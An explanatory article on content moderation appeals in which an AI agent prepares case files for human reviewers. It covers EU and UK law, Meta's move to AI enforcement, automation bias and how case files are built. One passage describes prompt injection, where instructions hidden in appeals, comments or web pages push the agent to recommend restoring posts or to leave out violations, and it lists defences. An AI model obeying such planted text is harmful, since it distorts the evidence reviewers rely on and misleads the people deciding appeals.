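# Content moderation appeals in which an AI agent prepares the case and a human decides

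## Moderation appeals and the division of work between agent and reviewer

A content moderation appeal, which EU law calls an internal complaint, is a user's request that an online platform reconsider a moderation decision, such as the removal of a post or the closure of an account. Users in the EU file tens of millions of appeals a year. Handling each one involves finding the post, reading what surrounded it, working out which rule applied, and checking how the platform has treated similar posts. Language models can now do much of that work. In one design, an AI agent gathers the material and writes it up, and a human reviewer alone decides whether the original decision stands. This speeds up the process and leaves the judgment to a person, but that person relies mostly on the material the agent provides.

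### From first decision to outcome

Platforms document the stages of an appeal fairly well but publish almost nothing about what the reviewer sees on screen. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the EU from January to June 2025, describes most of the stages for Facebook. The Digital Services Act is the EU's law on the duties of online platforms. In an invented example, a supporter writes "We'll bury them on Saturday" under a football club's announcement of its next match.

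Moderation begins when a user reports a post or, much more often, when software flags it. Facebook limits how fast an account can act, which blocks bots; it compares new material with copies of known violations; and it uses AI models to estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. If a model rates the supporter's comment a probable threat, the system may remove the comment, reduce its reach, or send it to a person, depending on the result. Most removals are automated. In those six months, automation accounted for 19.3 million of Facebook's 23.8 million removals of content in the EU, or about 81%, excluding advertising and Marketplace listings. It also accounted for about 97% of 108.7 million account terminations.

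The supporter then receives a "statement of reasons", which must give a specific reason for the restriction and cite the law or term of service behind it, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. The supporter can appeal, but may not be able to explain much. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports that the Commission reached a preliminary finding in October 2025 that Meta's appeals do not let users supply supporting evidence. Meta denies any breach. If the supporter cannot point to the match announcement, somebody at the platform, or some software, has to find it.

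At this stage, the agent would retrieve the comment, the announcement above it, the account's history, the rule on threats, and a few precedents (past moderation or appeal decisions that may guide the present one). It gives this material to the reviewer, who reads it, checks whatever seems to need checking, and decides whether to restore the comment or leave it down. If the comment stays down, the supporter may still be able to go to an out-of-court dispute body or to the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions.

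### Three ways to divide the work

Software can decide an appeal alone, recommend an outcome for a person to confirm or reject, or prepare the material and leave the decision to a person, with or without suggesting an outcome. EU law rules out purely automated decisions on appeals, so the choice there is between recommending and preparing.

Outsiders have trouble telling which arrangement a platform uses, and the confusion starts with first decisions. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, recount earlier findings that X, Facebook and Instagram disclosed heavy use of fully automated moderation in their periodic reports but did not mark those actions as fully automated in the records they sent to the EU's database of individual decisions. If a company's own filings conflict on whether a person took part, outsiders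 can learn little from a phrase such as "human review" about what the person did.

A few terms help to describe what can go wrong, and the football comment can serve for all of them.

- An agent is a language-model system that can search, call tools and write, used here to prepare a case but not to decide it. Given the supporter's appeal, it searches the thread and drafts a summary.
- The case file is everything the agent hands to the reviewer: summary, evidence, rule, precedents and any suggested outcome. For the supporter, it might hold the comment, the rule on threats and two earlier decisions about the word "bury".
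- The lean is the outcome that a case file favours, whether through an open recommendation or through selection and wording. A summary that begins "User with two prior violations threatened a rival group" leans towards confirming the removal, even with no recommendation at the end.
- Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without adequate checking, even against contrary evidence. After two hundred sound case files, a reviewer stops opening the threads.
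- A commission error occurs when the reviewer follows a wrong suggestion. The file recommends confirming the removal, and the reviewer does so although the match announcement is on the screen.
- An omission error occurs when the reviewer fails to notice something because the system did not point to it. The file leaves out the announcement, and the reviewer never looks for it.

A recommendation gives the reviewer an answer to start from, but a file without one can also influence the decision. If an agent selects five of the supporter's four hundred earlier comments, its selection shapes the reviewer's impression of the supporter, as does the order of the summary. Deleting the line "suggested outcome: confirm" does not remove this influence. Facebook's reviewers already work with a mild form of it. Meta's report mentions a tool that can highlight slurs and dangerous organisations in the text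 under review. Such a tool draws attention to a word that may break the rule without also highlighting the sentence that may excuse it.

Time pressure further narrows the gap between giving a reviewer a summary and giving them a recommendation. A reviewer can accept the agent's file with one click but needs minutes to search the thread again. Meta reports a median of 0.9 hours for deciding appeals by content creators and account owners on Facebook and Instagram, so in half of those cases any queueing and human reading took no more than 0.9 hours in total. A hurried reviewer who finds a summary plausible and accepts the conclusion it suggests is doing much the same thing as one who confirms a recommendation. This is an inference from the task's design, not a measurement of moderators at work. Conversely, a reviewer who receives only a recommendation, but sets it aside until they have read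 the whole thread, has still decided the case themselves.

### How many appeals, and how many succeed

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems since the right to appeal took effect. Platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. The Commission also reports that in the first half of 2025, platforms took 99% of their moderation decisions under their own terms and conditions rather than in response to reports of illegal content. A reviewer's daily work is therefore mostly reading the platform's own rules, which the company can change at any time.

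The transparency reports for the second half of 2025 made platforms easier to compare. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) describes them as the first to use a common, machine-readable template. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog analysis of those reports, counts 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. It gives an average reversal rate of 39.1%, including partial reversals, but the rates behind that average vary greatly.

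| Service, second half of 2025 | Complaints | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 514,510 | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2,259,329 | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 427,067 | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15,411,338 | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 130,767 | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7,012,932 | 9.6% |
| Google Search | 17,815,060 | not disclosed |

These figures are second-hand, and the analysis adds up a platform's separate services or surfaces where the platform gave no total, so the percentages deserve caution. Trujillo and colleagues also found problems of formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness in the filings of all eight of the largest social media platforms for the same half-year. Their main tests covered other parts of the reports, such as user numbers and automated moderation, and did not include complaints, but the complaint figures probably have similar problems.

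Part of the spread probably comes from differences in what each service moderates. Rates vary widely even within Facebook, according to its own report for the first half of 2025. Users filed 2,253,559 appeals against removals of ordinary content, and Facebook restored 786,034 items, or about 35%. The rate was about 94% for removals under its cybersecurity rule, 55% for adult nudity, 16% for violence and incitement (the category that would cover the football comment), and 12% for hateful conduct. These rates are approximate because some restorations belong to appeals from an earlier period. A marketplace with many mistaken product takedowns would therefore report very different numbers from a video site with many disputes over hate speech, even if their reviewers were equally careful.

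Appeal success rates also depend on which appeals are counted. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* covers appeals from people who had reported something on Tumblr. Of 153 appeals, the company approved one, rejected eight, and classed 144 as invalid because they did not contest any earlier decision. The success rate is under 1% if the invalid appeals are included and 11% if they are excluded.

A reversal rate differs from an error rate, though the blog analysis comes close to equating them when it calls the reversal rate the nearest thing to a self-graded error rate. Users appeal only some decisions, presumably more often when they think they have a case, and a reversal doesn't always mean the original decision was a mistake. Snap's *Union européenne* (2026) reports 12,246 appeals in 2025 against enforcement over child sexual abuse imagery, of which the company granted 1,012, or 8.26%. According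 to the report, the granted appeals include decisions that were correct when Snap made them but no longer fitted its policy by the time of the appeal.

The two measures are hard to reconcile in TikTok's figures. Social Media Today reports TikTok's statement that it removed about 112 million pieces of content in the second half of 2025, that automated systems handled 93.8% of violating content without human review, and that 97.6% of automated decisions proved correct. At that rate, about 2.5 million automated removals would be errors. But 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints led to reversals, which is about 7.1 million. The totals alone are not enough to explain the gap. Many of the complaints may have concerned accounts or other measures rather than removed content, or TikTok may restore a lot of content without counting the removals as mistakes.

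The reversal rate also does not show how often reviewers disagree with the agent. A reversal undoes the platform's original decision, whereas an override is a reviewer's decision against the outcome the case file leans towards. If the file on the football comment leans towards restoring it and the reviewer follows it, the platform records a reversal even though there was no override. A platform could therefore reverse 40% of appealed decisions without its reviewers ever disagreeing with the agent.

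### Meta's shift to AI enforcement

One public dispute over who should do this work concerns Meta, which announced in March 2026 that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI systems for enforcement and rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools are built on large language models. Meta said that in early tests the tools caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It also released an AI support assistant that helps users understand why a post was removed and how they can appeal.

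Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) makes the clearest commitment to having people decide appeals, listing "making the final decision on appeals of account disablement" among the tasks of the company's expert teams. The March announcement is vaguer, stating that people will continue to "play a key role" in such appeals. Neither text describes how people or AI prepare those cases. Meta states that users can still appeal decisions about single posts, but does not specify there who decides those appeals.

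Leaving account appeals entirely to people creates a large workload. Facebook received 3,802,328 appeals against account terminations in the EU in the first half of 2025, around 21,000 a day, and restored 861,537 accounts. At an assumed five minutes each, the appeals would take about 317,000 hours, or roughly half a year's work for 350 people. Having software prepare the cases is the obvious way to reduce that time. It is not known whether Meta does this, and outsiders have had little chance to see the evidence behind its bans. According to MyJoyOnline, the Appeals Centre, an out-of-court dispute body, complained that Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 account-ban cases.

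The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that language models have already taken over about half of Meta's human review requests, with a target above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Hutchinson (2026), citing Axios, also gives half as the current share, but the headline, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, applies the 90% to staff rather than review requests. The Decoder adds that the models learned from human reviewers' past decisions. If Meta were to use the same model to remove a post and later prepare the appeal, a misreading in the removal could well recur in the case file.

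In November 2026, Meta employees described to the Guardian "skeleton teams" and automated tools that miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove legitimate posts. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes one of them on the difficulty of reaching anyone who can help with a highly nuanced case: "It's so much more difficult now." Accounts differ on the size of the staff cuts. Harrison Dupré reports that some teams have two-thirds or half of their former staff left, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), on the news site bdnews24, reports that layoffs shrank some groups by half or two-thirds. The bdnews24 article also cites a monitoring group, Repro Uncensored, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, though such counts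 depend partly on how many people know to report to the group.

Meta replied that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more actual violations. It also said that users can appeal and that claims of political bias are baseless. The 13% is a relative reduction, reported without the human error rate. For example, if human reviewers got 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, the new systems would get 87 wrong.

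The 13% is also an average, and the employees' complaint is about the cases that an average hides. In Facebook's own figures from before the new rollout, the share of automated actions on ordinary content that the platform later undid ranged from 5.9% for Slovenian to 24.7% for Maltese, with Italian at 23.1%. Differences in how readily people appeal may account for some of that variation. Even so, Meta and its employees could both be right, because mistakes could fall overall while rising in the languages and borderline posts where a user most needs a person. The 13% also measures first enforcement across all sorts of content, not appeals, and most of that content is presumably easier to judge than what reaches a reviewer.

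Independent checking of these claims has barely begun. Meta's own measurements are also becoming more automated. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions using AI to help estimate how common violating content is. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), the Oversight Board's co-chairs welcomed the March plan for its possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and less exposure of reviewers to horrific material. They also asked for independent oversight and for Meta to publish its test results.

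In October the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into the use of language models in moderation across the industry. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board invites comments on when systems should pass a case to human review, how to test and audit them, and what users should learn about appeals. The Board has had early access to Meta's new system, but on confidential terms. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the Board will also, for the first time, review how Meta disables accounts, the one area where Meta has promised that a person makes the final decision on appeal.

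## What the law requires of the human decision

Lawyers disagree about the sentence in Article 20 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) that largely determines whether EU law already requires Meta to leave appeals to a person. Some read it as requiring a person to take part in every appeal, while others think it lets software decide appeals as long as qualified staff supervise the system. Data protection law adds a separate test, which a platform could fail even with a human reviewer on every case if the reviewers follow their case files too closely.

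### The right to appeal under Article 20

Article 20 applies to online platforms, which are services that store users' content and distribute it to the public. Small firms are exempt, and *Principles of the Digital Services Act* (Husovec, 2024) puts the threshold at 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. Both sides of a moderation dispute can appeal. The football supporter can contest the removal of "We'll bury them on Saturday". If the platform had left the comment up, a rival fan who had reported it as illegal could contest that decision. If a platform grants only part of what the reporter asked for, the reporter and the person who posted the content can both appeal at once.

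The right to appeal covers decisions on whether to remove or hide content, suspend or close an account, withdraw the service, or stop a user earning money from content. It applies whether the platform relied on the law or on its own rules. According to Husovec, it does not cover warning labels, added context, or most removals that follow a formal order from a national authority. Users have six months to appeal, and appealing is free.

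The platform must handle the appeal diligently and without arbitrariness or discrimination, and must reverse its decision without undue delay if the appeal gives it sufficient grounds. Husovec infers that the platform has to keep a disputed post until the six months are over, because it could not restore a post it had deleted. This helps an agent that has to find the post later. But the argument doesn't cover the posts around it, so the supporter's comment could still be available after the club's match announcement is gone.

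The platform must then send the user a "reasoned decision" and tell them about the out-of-court dispute bodies. The DSA does not list what the reasons must contain. Husovec expects at least a proper response to the user's objections. If the supporter explains that the comment was about a football match, a reply that only repeats the rule on threats would not meet that standard.

### Whether a person must decide every appeal

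Paragraph 6, the disputed sentence, requires platforms to decide appeals "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and "not solely" by automated means, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

The stricter reading applies this to each decision separately. Paragraph 6 refers to the decisions in paragraph 5, which are the reasoned answers that platforms send to individual users. If software rejected the supporter's appeal and nobody looked at it, that decision rested solely on automated means, regardless of what staff supervised elsewhere.

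Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024) that people must review the complaint-handling system as a whole but need not examine every case. They accept that human review of each appeal might look like the natural interpretation, but they think the word "supervision" leaves room for a higher-level role. They also rely on Recital 58, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the law, which says platforms should have complaint-handling systems that "are subject to human review where automated means are used" (Hannes Snellman, *Recital DSA 58*). Grammatically, "subject to human review" describes the systems rather than the individual complaints.

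EU copyright law offers some further support for the view that the Digital Services Act does not require human review of each individual decision. Article 17(9) of the Copyright Directive requires human review of "decisions to disable access to or remove uploaded content", so the legislators knew how to require it for individual decisions, yet they wrote "systems" in Recital 58 of the Act. But Article 20 of the Act applies its requirement to decisions, and the EU Court of Justice has long held that a recital cannot override the provision it explains.

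Much of Griffin and Stallman's case is practical. They note that YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, and they quote the legal scholar Evelyn Douek's view that even the fraction of removals that users appeal would overload any practicable workforce. Moderators already work to demanding quotas and tend to defer to software, so they would probably rubber-stamp more decisions if given more appeals. Griffin and Stallman also find it remarkable that the DSA barely regulates moderators' pay, training or working conditions, if the law really depends on moderators to correct the software's mistakes.

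They would rather have a smaller group of well-paid policy experts examine representative samples of decisions. The experts would need to know what triggered each automated flag, and their feedback would go back into the system. If the software misclassified news reports about terrorism as terrorist propaganda, for example, an expert could identify the features that separate the two. In the football case, a reviewer who restores the supporter's comment corrects one wrongful removal, but an expert who noticed that the software kept misinterpreting "bury" in sports threads could prevent thousands, including removals of comments by users who would never have appealed.

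Griffin and Stallman make an exception for account closures. They say someone about to lose all access to a platform should be able to appeal to a human representative and communicate with them properly, except in narrow cases such as spam and duplicate accounts. This exception could cover most appeals, because Facebook's EU users filed more appeals over closed accounts than over ordinary content in the first half of 2025. Many of the closed accounts may have been spam or duplicates, but owners often dispute whether their accounts are spam.

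The best reply to the sampling proposal is that a user whose appeal is not in the sample may benefit from a better system next year, but their own post stays down. Article 20 gives a remedy to the person who complains, and Recital 58 begins with the principle that users should be able to contest decisions "easily and effectively". The DSA also has other tools for checking whole systems, such as requiring very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their moderation creates and to pay for independent audits. If paragraph 6 required only supervision of the system, it would add little for those platforms, though it would still add something for medium-sized ones.

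The workload argument, which dates from February 2024, holds that people cannot review every appeal. It is weaker when an agent prepares the cases. If a case file cut a reviewer's time per appeal from ten minutes to two, the same staff could decide five times as many appeals. But each decision would rely more on the software, which strengthens the argument that human review may not be worth much.

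The wording seems to favor the stricter reading, because "not solely" qualifies the decisions themselves. Husovec similarly writes that humans must oversee the reasoned decisions, though "oversee" leaves some of the ambiguity. A platform that uses an agent to prepare cases and a person to decide them formally complies with either reading, but neither establishes how much of the case that person must read. The duty of diligence may help answer that, since it is hard to call a decision diligent if the appeal depended on the thread and the reviewer never opened it.

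### Why a person takes part at all

How much the reviewer should do depends on the reviewer's purpose, on which the DSA offers little guidance. Griffin and Stallman borrow a list of possible reasons for involving a person from the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price. The person may correct the system's errors, justify its decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, be held accountable, connect the system with its users, or keep a job. For appeals, Griffin and Stallman give most weight to correction, justification and the connection with users.

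Human review is meant partly to correct the software's mistakes, and this is the purpose most directly at risk when an agent prepares the file. A person corrects software by noticing something it missed, which is difficult when the software also selects what the person sees. If the agent leaves the match announcement out of the file, the reviewer sees only a threatening sentence and a rule against threats.

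The threat to justification is less obvious, because an agent can make the reasons look better by drafting a fluent explanation before the reviewer has decided anything. If the reviewer then approves the draft with a click, the supporter receives a well-argued letter whose arguments played no part in the reviewer's decision.

Griffin and Stallman doubt that a quick glance from a badly paid worker does much for a user's dignity. This is a good objection to quick glances but a weaker one to human attention in general. A user who loses an account with ten years of photographs may reasonably care whether a person read their explanation or only a two-line summary. An agent could give reviewers more time for such cases by doing the routine searching, but a platform could also use the agent as a reason to give them less time.

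Griffin and Stallman consider accountability less relevant because the DSA already makes the company answerable. Inside the company, though, an agent's file can lead to the wrong person being blamed. The log will record that a named reviewer confirmed the removal, even if that reviewer never received the decisive evidence, and a later quality check might count this as the reviewer's mistake.

### When a human decision still counts as automated

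Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, confirmed that the DSA does not displace this right in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), a draft for public consultation. An appeal under Article 20 of the DSA leaves the user's GDPR remedies intact. According to Mondaq's summary of the guidelines, *The Digital Services Act and the GDPR*, removing content or suspending an account may be a solely automated decision unless there is a human in the loop.

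Under guidance from the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, human oversight should be meaningful, and the person responsible should have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data. Simply having a person in the process is not enough. An appeals reviewer with full authority to restore an account may still fail the condition about data because the agent left something out. *EDPB guidelines on the DSA-GDPR interplay* (2025), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, applies a similar standard to recruitment, where a job candidate who challenges an automated shortlist is entitled to a meaningful human review.

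Courts have examined whether people really made the decisions attributed to them. Uber closed some drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and argued that its staff had made the decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown its staff's role to be much more than symbolic.

The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency used software to calculate how likely people were to repay their debts and sold the scores to banks. After a bank refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost all loan applicants with poor scores. The Court was also concerned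 that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank would not know enough to explain it.

In some ways, an agent that prepares appeals is like SCHUFA, and the reviewer is like the bank. If an agent's file on a closed account recommended "confirm closure, high confidence", and reviewers followed such recommendations 99 times out of 100, whether Article 22 applied would depend on several things.

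- **The effect on the user.** Closing an account that someone needs for work probably counts as significant. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court treated even a temporary restriction on the visibility of a user's account on X as a decision covered by Article 22. Removing a single football comment probably has too little effect, although one could argue that every removal has legal effects because it enforces the contract between user and platform.
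- **The content of the file.** SCHUFA's score was an automated evaluation of a person. A recommendation based on a user's past violations resembles it fairly closely, whereas a copy of the thread and the rule, with no assessment, does not.
- **The reviewers' reliance on it.** An agreement rate of 99% looks bad, but careful reviewers would also agree with a very accurate agent. It is more informative to look at the files that were wrong. If reviewers follow those as readily as the others, the agent is in effect making the decisions.
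- **The companies involved.** SCHUFA and the bank were separate firms, which created the gap that worried the Court. A platform that runs its own agent has all the information and owes the explanation itself, so a court might see no gap to close. A platform that buys its agent from a vendor looks more like the bank.

A file that firmly recommends closing an account could therefore fall under the ruling if reviewers almost never depart from the recommendation, even when it is wrong. The ruling probably would not cover a file that neutrally presents the evidence about one comment. This is an extrapolation from credit scoring, where one company produced the score and another made the decision. Platforms have a serious counterargument because they do both themselves.

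If Article 22 does apply, the platform may still automate the decision when a contract makes this necessary, when the law authorises it, or when the user has explicitly consented, but it must provide safeguards. Where it relies on contract or consent, these include letting the user obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. In moderation, the appeal is the obvious place to provide these safeguards. Facebook automates nearly all of its account closures in the EU, so the person who reviews the appeal may be the safeguard that makes the closure lawful. If that person's decision also counts as automated, the safeguard has failed.

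### The AI Act's rule on automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act explicitly names automation bias. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. A reviewer who decides an appeal using an agent's case file is in this situation, but Article 14 does not apply because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include content moderation. During the negotiations, the European Parliament tried unsuccessfully to add social media recommender systems to the list. The Commission can extend the list.

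The closest entry covers AI that helps judicial authorities research facts and law and apply the law to the facts, along with similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. An appeals agent does similar work with a platform's rules, but a platform that reviews its own decisions is neither a court nor an independent dispute body. Even the out-of-court dispute bodies under the DSA may fall outside the entry, because a recital limits it to proceedings with legal effects for the parties, and their decisions do not bind platforms.

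Adding moderation to the list might not settle the matter either. The AI Act exempts some systems that only do a preparatory task and do not materially influence the outcome, unless they profile people. The maker of an appeals agent could try to rely on that exemption, but would then face much the same question as in SCHUFA, namely whether the preparation had already largely determined the decision.

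### The Commission's case on Meta's appeals

The European Commission's case against Meta concerned a more basic part of Article 20, the user's chance to explain. The Commission opened proceedings in April 2024 and in October 2025 reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the appeals did not appear to allow explanations or supporting evidence. According to Ströbele Romero's *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (2026), someone whose Facebook page Meta had blocked could not, for example, attach documents to prove that the page was theirs. The duty to reverse wrong decisions depends on the grounds that an appeal contains, and users can hardly supply grounds if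 they cannot write anything.

The European Commission closed the appeals part of its case against Meta on 30 November 2026 without a fine. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, the commitments are now legally binding and Meta has four months to carry them out, so the changes are due by the end of March 2027. Users will get a text box to explain their appeal and can attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). The Commission has also closed the part of the case about reporting illegal content, but it is still investigating misleading advertising, disinformation and other matters.

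Closing these parts does not mean that the Commission found Meta compliant. The Commission told netzpolitik.org, the German news site that published Ströbele Romero's article, that the changes concern only specific provisions and that it may open new proceedings. It currently has no open proceedings on Meta's moderation or appeals.

Under the new system, the football supporter could attach a screenshot of the match announcement. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the monitoring group Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to explain who will examine such evidence and what part automation will play. The commitments reported so far do not cover this. If an agent leaves the screenshot out of the summary, the reviewer may still decide without it. The case also does not settle the dispute over paragraph 6, because the reported findings concerned what users could submit and the commitments replaced a final ruling.

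### The United Kingdom's different approach

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 also requires platforms to run a complaints procedure for users whose content they remove as illegal or whose accounts they restrict because of it. The procedure must be transparent and easy to use, and the platform must take appropriate action in response to complaints. But the Act has no equivalent of paragraph 6 and doesn't require a person to take part in the decision.

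Under section 192 of the UK's Online Safety Act, a platform that judges whether content is illegal, or belongs to another category the Act regulates, must use all the relevant information reasonably available to it. What counts as reasonably available depends partly on the platform's size and capacity, and partly on whether people, software or both make the judgement. The Act therefore explicitly allows software alone to make these judgements.

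The two laws leave different gaps in the case of the football comment. A British platform could let software decide the appeal, but it would struggle to defend a finding that the comment was an illegal threat if that finding ignored the announcement directly above it. An EU platform could assign a person to the appeal but leave the announcement out of their file. Paragraph 6 would not obviously forbid that, although the duty of diligence might.

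Under UK data protection law, users can ask for human intervention in significant decisions that are solely automated. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". For ordinary posts, users are protected mainly by the duty to use available information. An agent may make that duty more demanding, because a platform whose software can retrieve a whole thread in seconds will find it harder to argue that the context was not reasonably available.

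## How the agent assembles the case file

An agent can retrieve a whole thread in seconds, but it then has to work out which parts matter. In an invented case, a shopkeeper in Germany posts a 40-second video. She holds a letter up to the camera and reads out "Am Freitag brennt dein Laden" ("Your shop will burn on Friday"). She says three shops in her street have received the same letter and asks anyone else who gets one to take it to the police. The caption is "Bitte teilen" ("Please share"). The platform's software removes the video as a threat, and she appeals.

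A reviewer who watches the whole video will probably restore it, but one who reads only a transcript might not, because the transcript doesn't mark which words are quoted and the letter appears only on screen.

Platforms have published little about how agents prepare appeals. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Google, describes language models that summarise evidence and users' explanations for appeal reviewers, but it draws mostly on research proposals. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a system in live use, but that system handles sellers' appeals on a shopping platform and proposes an outcome. The steps below are therefore a plausible design, and a platform may well merge or reorder them.

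| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the appeal | The form and the user's text | The user's reasons and a list of things to check | The agent overlooks a reason or obeys an instruction hidden in the text |
| Fetch the content | The post's identifier | The original post, caption, thread and comments | The agent stops at the post, or the context has gone |
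| Fetch the record and the rule | The decision's identifier and date | What triggered the removal, and the rule in force that day | The agent retrieves the wrong version or treats the removal as proof |
| Translate and transcribe | Speech, on-screen text, foreign languages | Timed text beside the original | Quotation, tone or a negation disappears |
| Search for outside context | Unfamiliar names, phrases and events | Dated excerpts from web pages | The agent finds the wrong event, or nothing |
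| Separate facts from inferences | Everything so far | Two separate lists | A guess about intent joins the facts |
| Write the summary | Both lists | A page that takes a minute or two to read | A caveat drops out or the wording slants |
| Attach sources | Each claim in the summary | A link to a passage or a second of video | The linked passage does not support the claim |

### Reading the appeal

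The information the agent starts with depends on the appeal form. TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, describes forms that range from a single click to a large free-text box. From a single click, the agent can learn which decision the user contests but not why. In a text box, users can explain the context, but they can also include false claims, abuse of staff, or information the company is legally required to handle another way. Longer forms discourage weak appeals and probably some good ones. Users often say they want to explain more but doubt that anybody will listen.

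Meta has tried giving users who appeal a menu of reasons for their post. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) reports that Meta received over seven million appeals against hate speech removals in February 2024, and that eight in ten of the users added context through the menu. One in five of those said they had posted "to raise awareness", which is more than a million claims in a month, and one in three said they had been joking.

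The shopkeeper would choose "to raise awareness", but so could somebody who had made a real threat. The choice is weak evidence about the video, but it helps the agent decide what to look for, such as a visible source for the words or a sentence condemning them. Often the post itself contains this kind of evidence. The Oversight Board describes an Instagram picture about breast cancer symptoms that Meta's software removed for nudity, even though the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese across the top.

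An appeal can also contain instructions aimed at the agent, such as a request to recommend restoring the post or to leave out earlier violations. The agent might follow them, because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the user's words as one stream of text and can confuse the two. Other people, including some who want the account closed, can put instructions in a comment, caption or web page that the agent is likely to open.

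Platforms can reduce this risk by marking user text as quoted material, giving the agent no tools that change posts or accounts, and running separate software that flags text addressed to an AI system. None of these measures removes the risk entirely. Because the agent cannot decide the appeal, an instruction it follows can only distort the file, but that may be enough to change the decision if the reviewer reads nothing else. If the file includes the user's exact words, the reviewer may notice the instruction.

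### Fetching the post, the record and the rule

Some platforms deliberately repeat the original review as closely as possible on appeal and add little new information. According to TSPA, this keeps the two stages consistent but makes a second mistake more likely if the original process caused the first. If one reviewer misread the shopkeeper's transcript, another reviewer with the same transcript could easily misread it too.

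The agent can look further, but somebody has to decide how far. One level up is enough for the football comment, because the match announcement is directly above it. But the shopkeeper may have posted a photograph of the letter the day before, and a search of the comments wouldn't find it. The agent also needs to distinguish a thread with no relevant context from one whose context somebody has since deleted. If the agent records "no context found" in both cases, the missing context in the second case will look like a point against the user.

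The enforcement record should show what triggered the removal, which is sometimes only a match with an item that a reviewer previously marked as a violation. In a case the Oversight Board describes, a reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to one of Meta's matching banks, and the software removed the cartoon wherever it appeared. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% succeeded, yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case. An agent that reported only "matches known violating image" would have made each appeal look hopeless. If it had also reported the outcomes of earlier appeals against the same entry, a reviewer could have seen that the entry was probably wrong.

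The rule may also have changed since the removal. TSPA notes that platforms can judge appeals under the current policy, so they don't have to train staff in old versions. In that case, the file needs both versions wherever they differ, so that the reviewer can check whether the removal was a mistake under the old rule and whether the new one allows the post back.

### Translation and outside context

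Translation often leaves out the knowledge that a moderator needs. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-C3MOD*, asked two graduate students, one from Indonesia and one from Germany, to judge 16 Korean comments in English translation. They were right in 18 of 32 judgements (56%). Both students called one comment offensive because it spoke of rooting out "pro-Japanese collaborators", but Korean annotators had judged it inoffensive. The term refers to people who cooperated with Japanese colonial rule, whom Koreans widely condemn.

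Park and colleagues then built a system to supply this knowledge. A language model marks the parts of a comment that depend on Korean facts, attitudes or internet culture, searches the web, and writes a note on what it finds. They instructed the model to include only objective context and did not ask it whether the comment was offensive. When three non-Koreans judged 12 comments before and after reading these notes, their accuracy rose from 22% to 61%. The test was very small, and some of the gain may come from seeing the same comments twice. The participants could also answer "I don't know", which helps explain why their initial accuracy was below chance.

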